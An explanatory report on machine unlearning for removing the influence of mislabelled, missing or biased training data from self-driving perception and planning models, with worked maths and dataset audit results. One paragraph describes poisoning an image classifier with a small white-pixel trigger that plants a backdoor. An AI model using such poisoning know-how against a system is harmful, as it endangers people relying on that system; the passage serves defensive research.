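# Removing the influence of biased or erroneous training data from safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars

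## How bad training data becomes a dangerous error, and what unlearning is meant to do

Self-driving cars rely on models that learn from photographs in which people have drawn boxes around pedestrians and vehicles, and from recordings of how human drivers steered and braked. If some of these examples are wrong, the model learns the mistakes. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Researchers first developed it to protect privacy, and have since begun to study it as a way to repair faulty models without retraining them from scratch.

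Trouble can start when an annotator drawing boxes around pedestrians in street photographs misses a woman half hidden behind a parked van. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, point out that standard training treats every region without a box as background. Training on that photograph therefore penalizes the detector, the model that finds objects in camera images, for finding her.

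For each candidate region, the detector outputs a probability c that the region contains an object. Where the region overlaps a labelled box, the penalty (the cross-entropy loss) is −log c, which shrinks as c approaches 1. Everywhere else it is −log(1 − c), which shrinks as c approaches 0. Because the half-hidden woman has no labelled box, the penalty is about 2.3 if the detector gives her a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 if it gives her 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty, so the photograph pushes the detector towards ignoring people who look like her. One such photograph among thousands has little effect, but if annotators habitually skip half-hidden people, the effects of all those photographs add up.

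Yang and colleagues tested the effect by randomly deleting boxes from two collections of everyday photographs. Detection accuracy fell as the share of deleted boxes rose. With the same number of labelled objects, a smaller set of fully labelled images also produced better results than a larger set with missing labels, so missing labels do harm beyond the loss of information. Human annotators, however, tend to miss small and hidden objects rather than random ones, so on a road, detection would probably suffer most for those objects.

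The effect of a missed detection depends on the rest of the car's software. In a conventional system, perception passes a list of objects to a prediction module, which estimates where they are heading. A planner then chooses a path, and a control module steers and brakes. If perception leaves a pedestrian off the list, the later modules don't account for that pedestrian. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, produced this failure in a simulator with Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. In one run, perception missed a pedestrian when the planner computed the car's path and again at close range, and the car hit the pedestrian. In another, detection was intermittent for four seconds and became steady only half a second before impact, too late for braking to prevent the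 collision.

A detector's isolated miss is usually harmless because the tracker retains objects from recent frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. A detector is dangerous when it keeps missing the same object, which a systematic gap in the training labels could plausibly cause.

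Researchers tested the steps in this chain separately. Pham and colleagues did not trace Apollo's misses back to its training data. Apollo also combines cameras with lidar (laser ranging), so a gap in camera labels alone might not cause it to miss an object. The team searched for scenes that perception handled badly, so the crashes they found cannot be used to estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary traffic.

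### What perception models and planners learn

A perception model learns to turn sensor readings into objects with positions and types, mostly from data labelled by annotators. A planner decides where the car should go. Some planners follow hand-written rules, but many now learn from driving logs. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a two-phase training process. Imitation learning first trains the model to predict what a human driver did, which makes it competent in common situations but weak in rare ones, where examples are sparse. Reinforcement learning then rewards safe outcomes, often in simulation, to improve how it handles the rare cases.

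Nebot and Berrio Perez also describe a shift towards end-to-end systems, in which one jointly trained network turns sensor input directly into steering and acceleration. A fault in the driving logs can then alter how the network represents pedestrians, and engineers have fewer boundaries between components where they can look for it. The same design can also reduce the effect of a detection error. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that planners' internal representations contained some information about objects that their detection outputs had missed.

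### Four kinds of bad data

Wrong labels include a cyclist marked as a pedestrian, a box in the wrong place, and a box around nothing (listed in *Smooth bounding box for object detection*, 2026). Random errors partly cancel out over a large dataset, but systematic ones don't. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that annotators who misread a guideline can confuse two classes throughout a dataset. Some examples have no clearly correct label. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) reports that a pedestrian detection model improved when highly ambiguous examples were left out of training.

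Missing annotations are the fault in the opening example. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators recheck four widely used datasets, two of them street scenes, and found that missing annotations were the main label error in all four. They are also hard to find, because there is no suspicious box for a checker to look at. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), which searched for unlabelled pedestrians in the KITTI street-scene dataset, points out that finding a missing box means searching the whole image.

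A biased sample can mislead a model even when every example in it is accurate, for instance by containing a misleading pattern. A car's next second of motion mostly continues its last, so a planner can score well by extrapolating its own past movement. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) tests for this shortcut by giving the planner several different destinations from the same starting history. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) shows the shortcut in driving models that also read a text record of the car's past positions. When the experimenters shifted that record slightly sideways on a straight road, the planned path veered off to follow it, even though the model's written reasoning about the scene was still correct.

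Training data can also be biased because it has too few examples of a group. *Motion Inspired Unsupervised Perception and Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2022) attributes weaker detection of cyclists on Waymo's public driving dataset to their rarity in the training set. Deleting data does little to fix this, because the problem is missing examples.

Training data can be poisoned, meaning that someone corrupts it deliberately. In one experiment, Goel and colleagues turned 0.3% of the pixels white near the bottom-right corner of some training images and relabelled all of those images as a single class. This gives the model a backdoor. It behaves normally until the white patch appears, then outputs the attacker's chosen class. A test set without the patch would not reveal the backdoor.

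### What counts as unlearning

The full training set D is divided into a forget set D_f, which holds the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set D_r, which holds the rest. If A is the training procedure, the original model is A(D), and retraining from scratch on D_r gives A(D_r). *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines unlearning as successful if nobody can distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one. Training involves chance, so even two retrained models will differ in their exact parameters. The comparison is therefore between the range of models that unlearning could produce and the range that retraining could produce.

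Exact unlearning guarantees that the result matches a model retrained without the removed data, usually because the developer prepared for it. A developer might split the data into ten parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their predictions by vote. Removing one photograph then means retraining only one of the ten models. Approximate unlearning edits the parameters of the existing model instead. A simple version takes a few training steps that raise the penalty on the forget set, often alongside steps that keep it low on the retain set. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026), a comparison of methods for correcting models trained on noisy labels, reports that unlearning often needs a few passes through the data where conventional retraining needs hundreds. However, the developer must test how closely the edited model matches a retrained one.

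These definitions grew out of privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask a company to erase their data, and Li and colleagues describe unlearning as the means of extending that erasure to models already trained on it. The forget set is the data that the person asks to have erased, and the aim is to leave no trace of it in the model. Nobody claims the data was wrong, and removing good data typically makes the model slightly worse.

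Corrective unlearning aims to stop an error. Goel and colleagues write S_m for all the bad training examples and S_f for those the developer has identified; the identified fraction is α = |S_f| / |S_m|. Suppose 1,000 photographs contain unlabelled half-hidden pedestrians and the developer has found 300 of them. Then α is 0.3, and the other 700 photographs are still in the retain set, which is why even full retraining can leave the error in place. Goel and colleagues therefore score a method on two things:

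- its accuracy on the affected domain, meaning the inputs on which the bad data does its damage, which ought to rise
- its accuracy on everything else, which ought not to fall

A detector can meet one of these two aims without meeting the other. A corrected detector might find half-hidden pedestrians reliably but still carry statistical traces of the deleted photographs, which would concern a privacy regulator but not a safety engineer. Another might pass every privacy audit and still miss pedestrians. A developer who only wants a correction can also keep the bad examples and use them to search for more like them.

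Goel and colleagues' scores don't transfer directly to self-driving cars. Their experiments used image classifiers, where the affected domain is easy to define, such as every image with the white patch or every image of a cat or dog. "Half-hidden pedestrians" has no clear boundary, and Goel and colleagues concede that developers cannot always identify the whole affected domain. Average accuracy also gives a distant person on the pavement the same weight as a child in the car's path.

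### The repair, step by step

Repair starts when somebody notices a failure. *Failing to Learn* (2017) observes that test drivers easily catch the car detecting objects that aren't there, because it brakes or swerves for no reason. A missed object often leaves no sign, since the car just drives on. Developers therefore also look for failures in simulation. In *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo describes pairing its driving model with a simulator that generates difficult situations and a "Critic" model that evaluates the driving.

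Engineers then have to trace the failure to data, which may be the least reliable step. Pham and colleagues found that the bad outcomes in their simulations often had several causes at once; in some collisions the planner had also drawn its path too close to the pedestrian. The fault could equally lie in a sensor. Research on corrective unlearning mostly starts after this step. Goel and colleagues assume that the developer already knows some of the data is bad, through monitoring or a tip-off. They explicitly set aside the case where the only clue is a wrong prediction after deployment, which is likely to be the most common case for a driving company.

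Goel and colleagues assume that the identified bad examples are a random sample of all the bad ones, as a developer would get by carefully auditing a random slice of the dataset. Working backwards from a crash instead gives a sample weighted towards photographs that resemble the crash scene. If the labelling fault also affects photographs of pedestrians at night or in wheelchairs, that sample could miss them.

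The developer updates the model and tests it on both the original failure and everything the old model did well. A negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. In a car, a single flip could outweigh the benefit of the repair. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe one check before deployment, a replay of fleet data in "shadow mode", in which engineers assess the new model's proposed paths against safety and comfort criteria. If the results satisfy the company and any regulator involved, the new version goes out to the fleet.

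### Other ways to make the correction

Developers updating a model have several older alternatives to unlearning. Retraining on cleaned data is the most straightforward and the most expensive. It also lets developers change the training procedure. Yang and colleagues, for example, replaced the standard penalty with one that treats unboxed regions as unknown, and recovered part of the accuracy lost to missing labels.

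Relabelling and fine-tuning means drawing the missing box and continuing to train the existing model on the corrected photograph. This seems the stronger choice for missing annotations. Deleting the photograph removes the missing-box error, but it also removes the correct boxes and gives the detector no example of what a half-hidden pedestrian looks like. Unlearning makes more sense where no correct version of the example exists or relabelling would cost too much.

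Developers can also add new data. *CorrectAD* (2025) automates this for end-to-end planners by using a language model to diagnose a failure and specify the scenes needed for fine-tuning. In its example, the model attributes a failure to dim light and faint road markings, so it specifies more dimly lit scenes with unclear markings. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a similar loop, in which companies collect difficult cases from their fleets and train on them.

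The last option is to put a rule or check around the driving model without changing the model itself. Waymo (2026) says that a separate onboard system monitors every path its driving model proposes. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes one of the company's vice presidents on the risks of competitors' single end-to-end models, a view that favours Waymo's own design. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) presents a research version that repairs a planner's output as it runs by checking it against physical geometry, without changing the planner's parameters. A rule can also be much cruder. After its cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones, Waymo kept them off freeways while it worked on a software fix, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Restrictions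 like this take effect quickly and are easy to verify, but they leave the fault in the software and only cover situations that somebody has foreseen.

### Three questions for the evidence

Whether unlearning belongs among these options depends on whether developers can find the bad data, whether removing its influence removes the error, and whether they can show this before release. Most of the experiments on whether removing the influence of bad data removes the error used small image classifiers, which are much simpler than a system that tracks moving people through several sensors. Showing before release that an error is gone is hard for any software fix, whatever caused the fault. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 2025 to stop its cars passing stopped school buses. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the US road-safety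 regulator is now examining whether the update worked, because most of the incidents came after it.

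## Theory: what can be proved about removing data from a trained model

Most mathematical work on unlearning assumes the bad examples are already known and analyzes how closely an update can match retraining without them. One method matches retraining exactly for any kind of model, but requires a lot of computation when the bad examples are scattered through the training data. Methods that require less computation have proofs mainly for models far simpler than the networks in a self-driving car.

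### Exact unlearning by splitting the data

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), the best-known way of splitting data between models that vote. The developer divides the data at random into equal parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each, with no information shared between models. With 20 shards, removing a photograph means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data.

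The result exactly matches full retraining because the other 19 models were never trained on the photograph and the developer retrains the twentieth without it. This holds for deep networks as well as simple models.

Slicing shortens retraining a little further. Within each shard, the developer trains on a first slice of the data, saves the parameters, adds a second slice, saves again, and so on. To remove a photograph, the developer goes back to the last save made before adding it and retrains from there. For a single removal, this cuts the expected retraining time by at most a third, because the later stages use the most data.

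These savings depend on where the errors are. Suppose an audit finds 100 wrong labels at random places in a dataset with 20 shards. A given shard avoids any one error with probability 0.95 and all 100 with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so about 99% of shards are expected to need retraining. Slicing saves little. A shard with five errors probably has one near the beginning, so going back to the save before it avoids only about 5% of the work on average.

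Ten scattered errors would affect 40% of the shards, and 60 would affect 95%. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the speed-up disappears once removals exceed about three times the number of shards. Using more shards delays the problem. With 1,000 shards, 100 errors would affect only about 10% of them, but each model would learn from a thousandth of the data.

Smaller shards reduce accuracy, and the loss is larger on harder tasks. With 20 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than two percentage points on house-number images and shopping records. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the same setup retrained only 1.36 times faster and lost about 19 points of top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the model's five best guesses). In a separate test, starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the loss considerably.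 Bourtoule and colleagues attribute the loss to having too few examples of each class in a shard, which would be a serious problem for a pedestrian detector. If a dataset has 200 photographs of wheelchair users, each of 20 models would learn from about ten. The car would also have to run 20 detectors on every camera frame and combine their detections.

Splitting the training data into shards works better when the errors are clustered. If one labelling contractor misread the guidelines and the developer had put all of that contractor's work in one shard, the developer would need to retrain only that shard to remove it. Bourtoule and colleagues propose a similar grouping for privacy, which puts together the data of people who are likely to ask for deletion. But the developer has to guess the right grouping before training, and a contractor's mistakes become visible only later.

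According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), removal requests must also be independent of the trained model. A developer who finds bad labels by studying the model's failures breaks this condition, because the list of deletions reflects randomness in the original training. The paper restores a guarantee by drawing the shards independently of one another. The remaining dependence probably matters little to a safety engineer, but it means that removal isn't strictly "exact" when developers find bad driving data in the most natural way.

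### Estimating the effect of one example

An approach that needs less computation is to keep the single trained model and calculate how its parameters would have differed without the bad example. The calculation uses two properties of the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian is a table of how those slopes change as the parameters change. With one parameter, the loss is a curve, the gradient is its slope, and the Hessian is its curvature.

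Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the calculation from classical statistics. They also use it to trace a model's errors back to training examples. Let θ be the parameters that minimize the average loss over n examples, so that the average gradient at θ is zero. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. The minimum moves to a point where the average gradient plus ε times the gradient of z is zero again. For a small move, the average gradient changes by roughly the Hessian H times the move, which gives:

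H × move + ε × gradient of z ≈ 0

move ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × gradient of z

Here H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, which plays the role of dividing by the curvature. Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. The influence-function estimate is therefore:

new θ ≈ old θ + (1/n) × H⁻¹ × gradient of z

Suppose five labels give the distance to the same parked car as 20, 21, 19, 20 and 70 metres, and the last is a typing error. The model is a single number θ, its estimate of the distance, and the loss for a label y is (θ − y)². Training gives the mean, 30 metres. The gradient for the wrong label is 2 × (30 − 70) = −80, and the Hessian is 2. The approximate estimate after removing the wrong label is 30 + (1/5) × (−80)/2 = 22 metres. Retraining on the other four labels gives their mean, 20 metres, which is the correct answer.

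The alternative is a Newton step on the retain set. It fits a parabola to the loss on the retained examples, using the slope and curvature at the old parameters, and jumps to the bottom of that parabola:

new θ = old θ − (retain-set Hessian)⁻¹ × retain-set gradient

At 30 metres, the gradients for the four good labels are 20, 18, 22 and 20, which average 20. The Hessian is again 2, so the step gives 30 − 20/2 = 20 metres, the correct answer. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) show in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* that the step is exact for a linear model with squared-error loss, because that loss is already a parabola.

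The influence estimate falls short because it assumes that the example's weight changes only slightly. It still divides by five labels when only four remain, so it makes only four fifths of the correction. The shortfall is negligible for one bad label in a million, but it grows with the share of bad data. In this simple model, removing a systematic fault that affects 20% of the labels would always leave a fifth of the correction undone. Descriptions of the Newton method differ on which data the Hessian should cover. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) calculates it over all the data, including the part to be removed, which would again give 22 here.

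A simple mean has an even easier exact method, which *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) uses as an illustration. The developer stores the mean and the number of labels, then subtracts the bad label from the total and divides by the number of labels left: (5 × 30 − 70)/4 = 20. The developer doesn't need the other labels, only how many there were. The number matters because a model trained on the three labels 70, 10 and 10 would also output 30 metres, and removing the 70 should then give 10 rather than 20.

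*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that, for several standard learning methods, different datasets can produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion. A carmaker that kept only the trained detector and the list of bad photographs might therefore lack the information to work out the correct repair. It would also have to keep the training data, or at least some record of it.

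### Why neither estimate is exact for a deep network

Both calculations assume that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and that training has reached its lowest point. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A strictly convex loss has at most one minimum, so if training reaches that minimum, retraining has one definite result, which the calculation tries to match.

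A deep network's loss has many valleys. Retraining from a new random start may end in a different valley from the original model, and a calculation based on the slope and curvature around the old parameters can't predict which one. Developers also usually stop training before it reaches the bottom of a valley, so the average gradient isn't zero and the Hessian may have negative curvature in some directions. A Newton step can increase the loss along those directions.

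One remedy is damping, which adds a positive number to the curvature in every direction to make the step head downhill. If the number is too small, the step remains unreliable. Zhang and colleagues proposed damping in 2024 to adapt the Newton step to non-convex models, according to *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026). Damping also shortens the step, so too much of it leaves the bad data's influence in place. In the distance example, adding 2 to the Hessian gives 30 − 20/4 = 25 metres, which leaves half the error.

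The Hessian's size is another obstacle. For a network with ten million parameters, it has 100 trillion entries, making it too large to calculate and invert directly. Koh and Liang instead estimate only the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient they need, which adds a further approximation.

The estimates can still be useful. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that predicted changes in the loss closely matched the changes after retraining. They also found the estimates informative for a small neural network, but there they measured the true effect by removing one example at a time and continuing training from the existing parameters, which tends to keep the network near the same minimum of the loss. Predicting the effect of removing thousands of photographs from a driving model, and checking the prediction against a model trained from scratch without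 them, would be a much harder test.

### Certified removal

Guo and colleagues turned the Newton step into a formal guarantee. Both training and unlearning involve chance, so they compare probabilities. Take any set T of possible models. Unlearning produces a model in T with some probability, and retraining without the deleted example produces one with another. Removal is certified at level ε if, for every T, every dataset and every deleted example:

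e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model is in T) / P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

This ε is different from the small weight used above. At ε = 0 the two distributions are identical. At ε = 0.1 the probabilities differ by at most about 11%. At ε = 1, which the team used in its experiments, they differ by a factor of up to 2.7. A looser version also allows a small additional difference δ.

The Newton step usually leaves a small error, which might reveal something about the deleted example. To hide it, Guo and colleagues add a random term to the loss when they first train the model. They also keep a running upper limit on the error from successive removals. Once that limit exceeds what the random term can hide, they retrain the model from scratch. Because the random term has to be in the loss during the original training, a carmaker couldn't use this procedure to certify removals from a detector it had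 trained without one.

In one experiment, the team classified photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bridges. Removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining, and the model could support more than 10,000 removals, but the method lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. The guarantee covered only the last, linear layer. The visual features came from a large network that other researchers had trained on public images, and the team removed nothing from that network. If every layer of a pedestrian detector were trained on street photographs, bad labels would also affect the features, and the guarantee would not cover that part of their influence.

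Guo and colleagues can extend the guarantee to the features by training the feature extractor with differential privacy, which adds enough noise to limit what any one example can contribute. On images of house numbers, with a strict ε of about 0.1, this method reached 71% accuracy, compared with 23% for a network trained entirely with such noise. An accuracy of 71% is still too low for any carmaker to accept in a detector.

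Bad data may also be among the hardest to remove. Guo and colleagues found that oddly shaped digits needed much larger corrections than typical ones, and a photograph with a wrong label is often unusual in the same way. Large corrections use up the error limit sooner. Marchant and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit this by designing training examples whose removal triggers full retraining. The guarantee would still hold under such an attack, but the method might no longer save time.

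Sekhari and colleagues use a similar definition but compare the unlearned model with the output of the same unlearning procedure when it has nothing to delete. This means the original model can be trained without added noise. They also ask how many examples a developer can delete before the model performs noticeably worse on new data. For convex losses, their method can delete a number proportional to n/d^(1/4), where n is the number of examples and d the number of parameters. Methods that don't use information about which examples are being deleted can delete only about n/d^(1/2). Ignoring constants, with a million examples and 10,000 parameters, that is 100,000 deletions compared with 10,000.

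The main assumption behind both guarantees is that the loss is convex, and the proofs also require it to be smooth. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) explains that convexity, with a suitable penalty on large parameters, ensures a single minimum. Its proof might extend to some non-convex losses if removing the data left the minimum in the same valley. That is plausible for one or two photographs, but may be less so for a systematic labelling fault, which could affect thousands.

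Several groups are trying to prove guarantees without assuming convexity, mostly by continuing to train the network on the retain set while adding noise. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) says that earlier methods of this kind needed a known limit on how sharply the loss can bend, which is hard to calculate for a modern network, and offers a method without that requirement. A guarantee can still be too weak to use, since an ε of 10 would allow probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single step raising the loss on the deleted example can work, but only for two-layer networks and data that meets special conditions. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods as "poorly understood".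 None of these results comes close to covering a full driving system.

Repairing a model does not require all of this precision. Guo and colleagues note that parameters close to the retrained ones are enough for correcting mislabelled data. A car would drive the same way whether it estimated a distance as 20 metres or 20.01.

### What closeness to retraining covers

The guarantee limits how likely unlearning is to produce an unsafe model, given how likely retraining is to produce one. Suppose retraining has probability p of producing a detector that misses half-hidden pedestrians too often. Certified unlearning then produces such a detector with probability at most e^ε × p + δ. If p is 0.1%, ε is 1 and δ is 0.0001, the limit is about 0.3%. However, the developer still needs to know p, and measuring it directly requires retraining and testing the model, which unlearning was supposed to avoid.

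The definition does not require p to be small. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that a model that ignores its training data would minimize the computation needed for deletion. A detector that always reported an empty road would meet the definition with ε = 0, because deleting photographs would never change it.

Deleting data exactly can make a model worse. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of estimating how often a fair coin lands heads. If 100 tosses give 50 heads and someone deletes ten of the heads, the exact new estimate falls from the correct 50% to 40/90, or 44%. Something similar could happen with distance labels if an audit flagged only those that were too large. Random errors in both directions partly cancel out, but deleting only the flagged labels would leave the errors that make cars seem too close.

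The guarantee also covers only the examples on the list. Suppose the parked car had a sixth label, also mistyped as 70 metres, and the audit found only one of the two errors. Training on all six labels gives about 37 metres. Removing the known error exactly gives 30, the same result as retraining without it, but still ten metres too far. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, report the same difficulty with whole categories of data, where deleting individual examples often leaves enough for a new model to relearn the unwanted pattern. They show how to choose deletions that remove more of the pattern. However, a later analysis of the approach, *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026), assumes that someone has already separated the unwanted examples from the rest, and acknowledges that this may be difficult.

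## Dataset audits: how much bad driving data there is and how much of it can be found

Researchers have looked for labelling errors most thoroughly in public collections of street photographs. Missing bounding boxes are common, although the count depends heavily on which objects annotators are expected to label. Automatic tools find only some of the errors. In an early audit in 2020, the software company Roboflow checked 15,000 images from a driving dataset published by Udacity, an online school, and found problems in about a third of them, including hundreds of unlabelled pedestrians.

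### Re-annotating KITTI and Cityscapes

Penquitt and colleagues published a much more thorough audit in September 2026. They paid for 5,000 hours of annotation work on two datasets of photographs taken from cars (KITTI and Cityscapes) and two of everyday photographs (COCO and Pascal VOC).

Three annotators in turn searched each image for one class of object at a time and put a point on everything that might belong to it. Two annotators then drew or corrected a box around each point. Next, at least 11 annotators chose a class for each object or answered that they couldn't tell. If nine of 11 choose "pedestrian", the object counts as a pedestrian with a probability of about 0.82. The team collected more answers for ambiguous objects, merged duplicate boxes, and adjusted the probabilities because annotators tend to accept whatever class the software suggests. On the Cityscapes training images,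 annotators only added objects to the existing labels.

The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. Labelled pedestrians rose from 4,487 to 7,381, and labelled seated people from 222 to 1,030. The number of labelled objects rose by 40% in COCO, 9% in Pascal VOC and 5% in Cityscapes.

Experts then searched a sample of images for objects that were still unlabeled. KITTI's original labels lacked 41.5% of the visible objects, and the new labels still lacked 11.6% despite the repeated checking. On Cityscapes, the figures were 11.1% and 3.8%.

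These rates describe research datasets. Self-driving car companies keep their training data private and may label it to a different standard, so their error rates could be higher or lower.

### Which unlabelled objects count as errors

Part of the increase on KITTI comes from Penquitt and colleagues labelling objects in areas that KITTI's creators had marked "don't care" and left unlabelled. Their broad count of missing boxes includes objects of any size with a probability of at least 0.5. Their strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a probability of at least 0.8. Both counts cover the whole image, but the appendix also gives figures for the area outside the "don't care" regions. The percentages below are relative to the 39,597 original labels.

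| Missing boxes on KITTI | Broad count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 22,710 (57.4%) | 961 (2.4%) |
| Outside "don't care" regions | 6,650 (16.8%) | 397 (1.0%) |

The 57.4% figure overstates the error rate, because most of those objects lie in areas that the original annotators deliberately left unlabelled. But the strict count leaves out people whom a car needs to detect. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at about 30 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in just over two seconds. For a pedestrian detector, the 16.8% figure is probably closer to the relevant rate than either whole-image figure, although it includes some objects too distant or unclear to matter.

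The training code determines whether unlabelled objects in "don't care" regions do harm. If the code skips those regions, the detector is not penalized for finding someone there. If a developer discards the markings, the code treats everyone inside those regions as background.

The strict count also changes which error is most common. Missing boxes outnumber badly placed ones on all four datasets in the broad count, but only on Cityscapes in the strict count. In the strict count, KITTI has 2,174 badly placed boxes, more than twice the number of missing ones. Some of these are actually pedestrians with no box of their own, because the audit classes an unlabelled object as "misaligned" if it partly overlaps an existing box. This can happen when an unlabelled person stands close to a labelled one.

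### Pedestrians on KITTI

Several of the same researchers had earlier checked only pedestrians, in 1,497 KITTI images with 896 original pedestrian labels. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* describes their procedure, REC√D (short for "rechecked"). Annotators answered two simple questions about each box: whether it held a real human and what that person was doing. The team combined the answers into a probability that the box held someone standing or walking.

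The paper reports that at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. This figure covers people at least 25 pixels tall, outside "don't care" regions, with a probability of at least 0.8. Of the 206 errors, 97 were people with no label and 109 were badly placed boxes. Including smaller, less certain and "don't care" cases raises the share to 49%. Forty-two pedestrians, about one for every 36 images, were unlabelled despite being at least 40 pixels tall and clearly visible to the annotators.

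Correcting labels can also introduce errors. The full procedure took nearly four minutes of annotators' time per box, not counting the removal of duplicates. A faster version, which asked 11 people only whether the box held a pedestrian, took about 38 seconds on top of drawing the box but introduced several hundred new errors. In the study, low-quality correction added more errors than it removed, so a carmaker that rushed its relabelling could make its dataset worse.

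### Faulty labels distort test scores

Test images usually come from the same labelling process as training images, so they tend to have the same gaps. Penquitt and colleagues measured the effect by scoring detectors on both the original and the corrected labels. They used average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the labelled objects, gives fewer false alarms and places its boxes more accurately.

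YOLOv8-L, a widely used detector that the team had trained further on KITTI's original labels, scored 74.7 on the original test labels and 26.7 on the corrected ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that takes the names of objects as text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Some of its apparent false alarms had been real objects without labels. Penquitt and colleagues report that rankings of detectors stayed largely stable across the datasets, but on KITTI these two swapped places, so a developer who chose between them using the original labels would have picked the one that did worse on the corrected labels.

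The team attributes YOLOv8-L's drop to overfitting, which means it learned the habits of KITTI's annotators too closely. Those habits probably include more than leaving out small objects, because its score on large objects also fell, from 77.5 to 41.9. The two sets of annotators may have drawn boxes by different conventions. In the REC√D study, some people outlined only the visible part of a half-hidden pedestrian, while others estimated where the whole body would be. Part of the drop may therefore reflect a change in convention rather than objects the detector missed.

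On Cityscapes, where the original labels were more complete, most scores rose by a few points. The corrected labels there also left out uncertain objects, which made the test easier.

These results matter for any repair because errors in the test labels can hide an improvement. Suppose a developer fixes a detector so that it finds half-hidden pedestrians, but the test photographs have no boxes around them. The test then counts each newly found pedestrian as a false alarm, and the better detector gets a lower score. The developer has to correct the test labels before measuring whether the repair worked.

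### How software looks for label errors

Having people search every image is expensive, so most automatic methods compare the labels with the predictions of a trained detector. If the detector predicts a pedestrian where the labels have no box, either the detector is wrong or a label is missing. A person then checks the most suspicious cases. The methods differ mainly in how they choose those cases.

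Loss inspection ranks possible label errors by their training penalty, from largest to smallest. The penalty is high when the detector confidently reports a pedestrian where the labels have no box, and it also covers badly placed boxes. The method needs a two-stage detector, which first proposes regions and then classifies them.

ObjectLab gives separate scores for overlooked objects, badly placed boxes and wrong classes. The original version checks for overlooked objects only among predictions with a confidence above 0.95. MetaDetect trains a second model to estimate whether each of the detector's predictions is correct. It flags predictions that are likely correct according to that model but match no label.

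Penquitt and colleagues tested all three methods against the errors in their broad count. For comparison, they also ranked the unmatched predictions by the detector's own confidence. The table gives results at the cut-off that best balanced false alarms against missed errors.

| Method | KITTI: flags that were real errors | KITTI: errors found | Cityscapes: flags that were real errors | Cityscapes: errors found |
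|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence | 57% | 62% | 28% | 44% |
| ObjectLab | 41% | 34% | 24% | 39% |
| MetaDetect | 51% | 16% | 24% | 34% |
| Loss inspection | 21% | 25% | 19% | 41% |

Plain confidence did best on both datasets. The comparison is slightly unfair to loss inspection, which had to use a different detector from the others. Checking every unmatched prediction, however unlikely, would have found nearly all of the errors, but on KITTI reviewers would have had to check about 56 predictions for each real error.

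The specialized methods had done better in earlier tests, which mostly used errors that researchers had inserted themselves. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) train a network to find inserted errors. They randomly delete some labels, change the class of others and add labels for objects that don't exist. They also released 459 real errors from Cityscapes. The later re-annotation found 5,249 missing boxes in the same dataset. The two projects defined errors differently, but the gap suggests that a list of several hundred confirmed errors can be far from complete. A network trained on random deletions may also be worst at finding missing labels for small and half-hidden people, the ones annotators actually miss.

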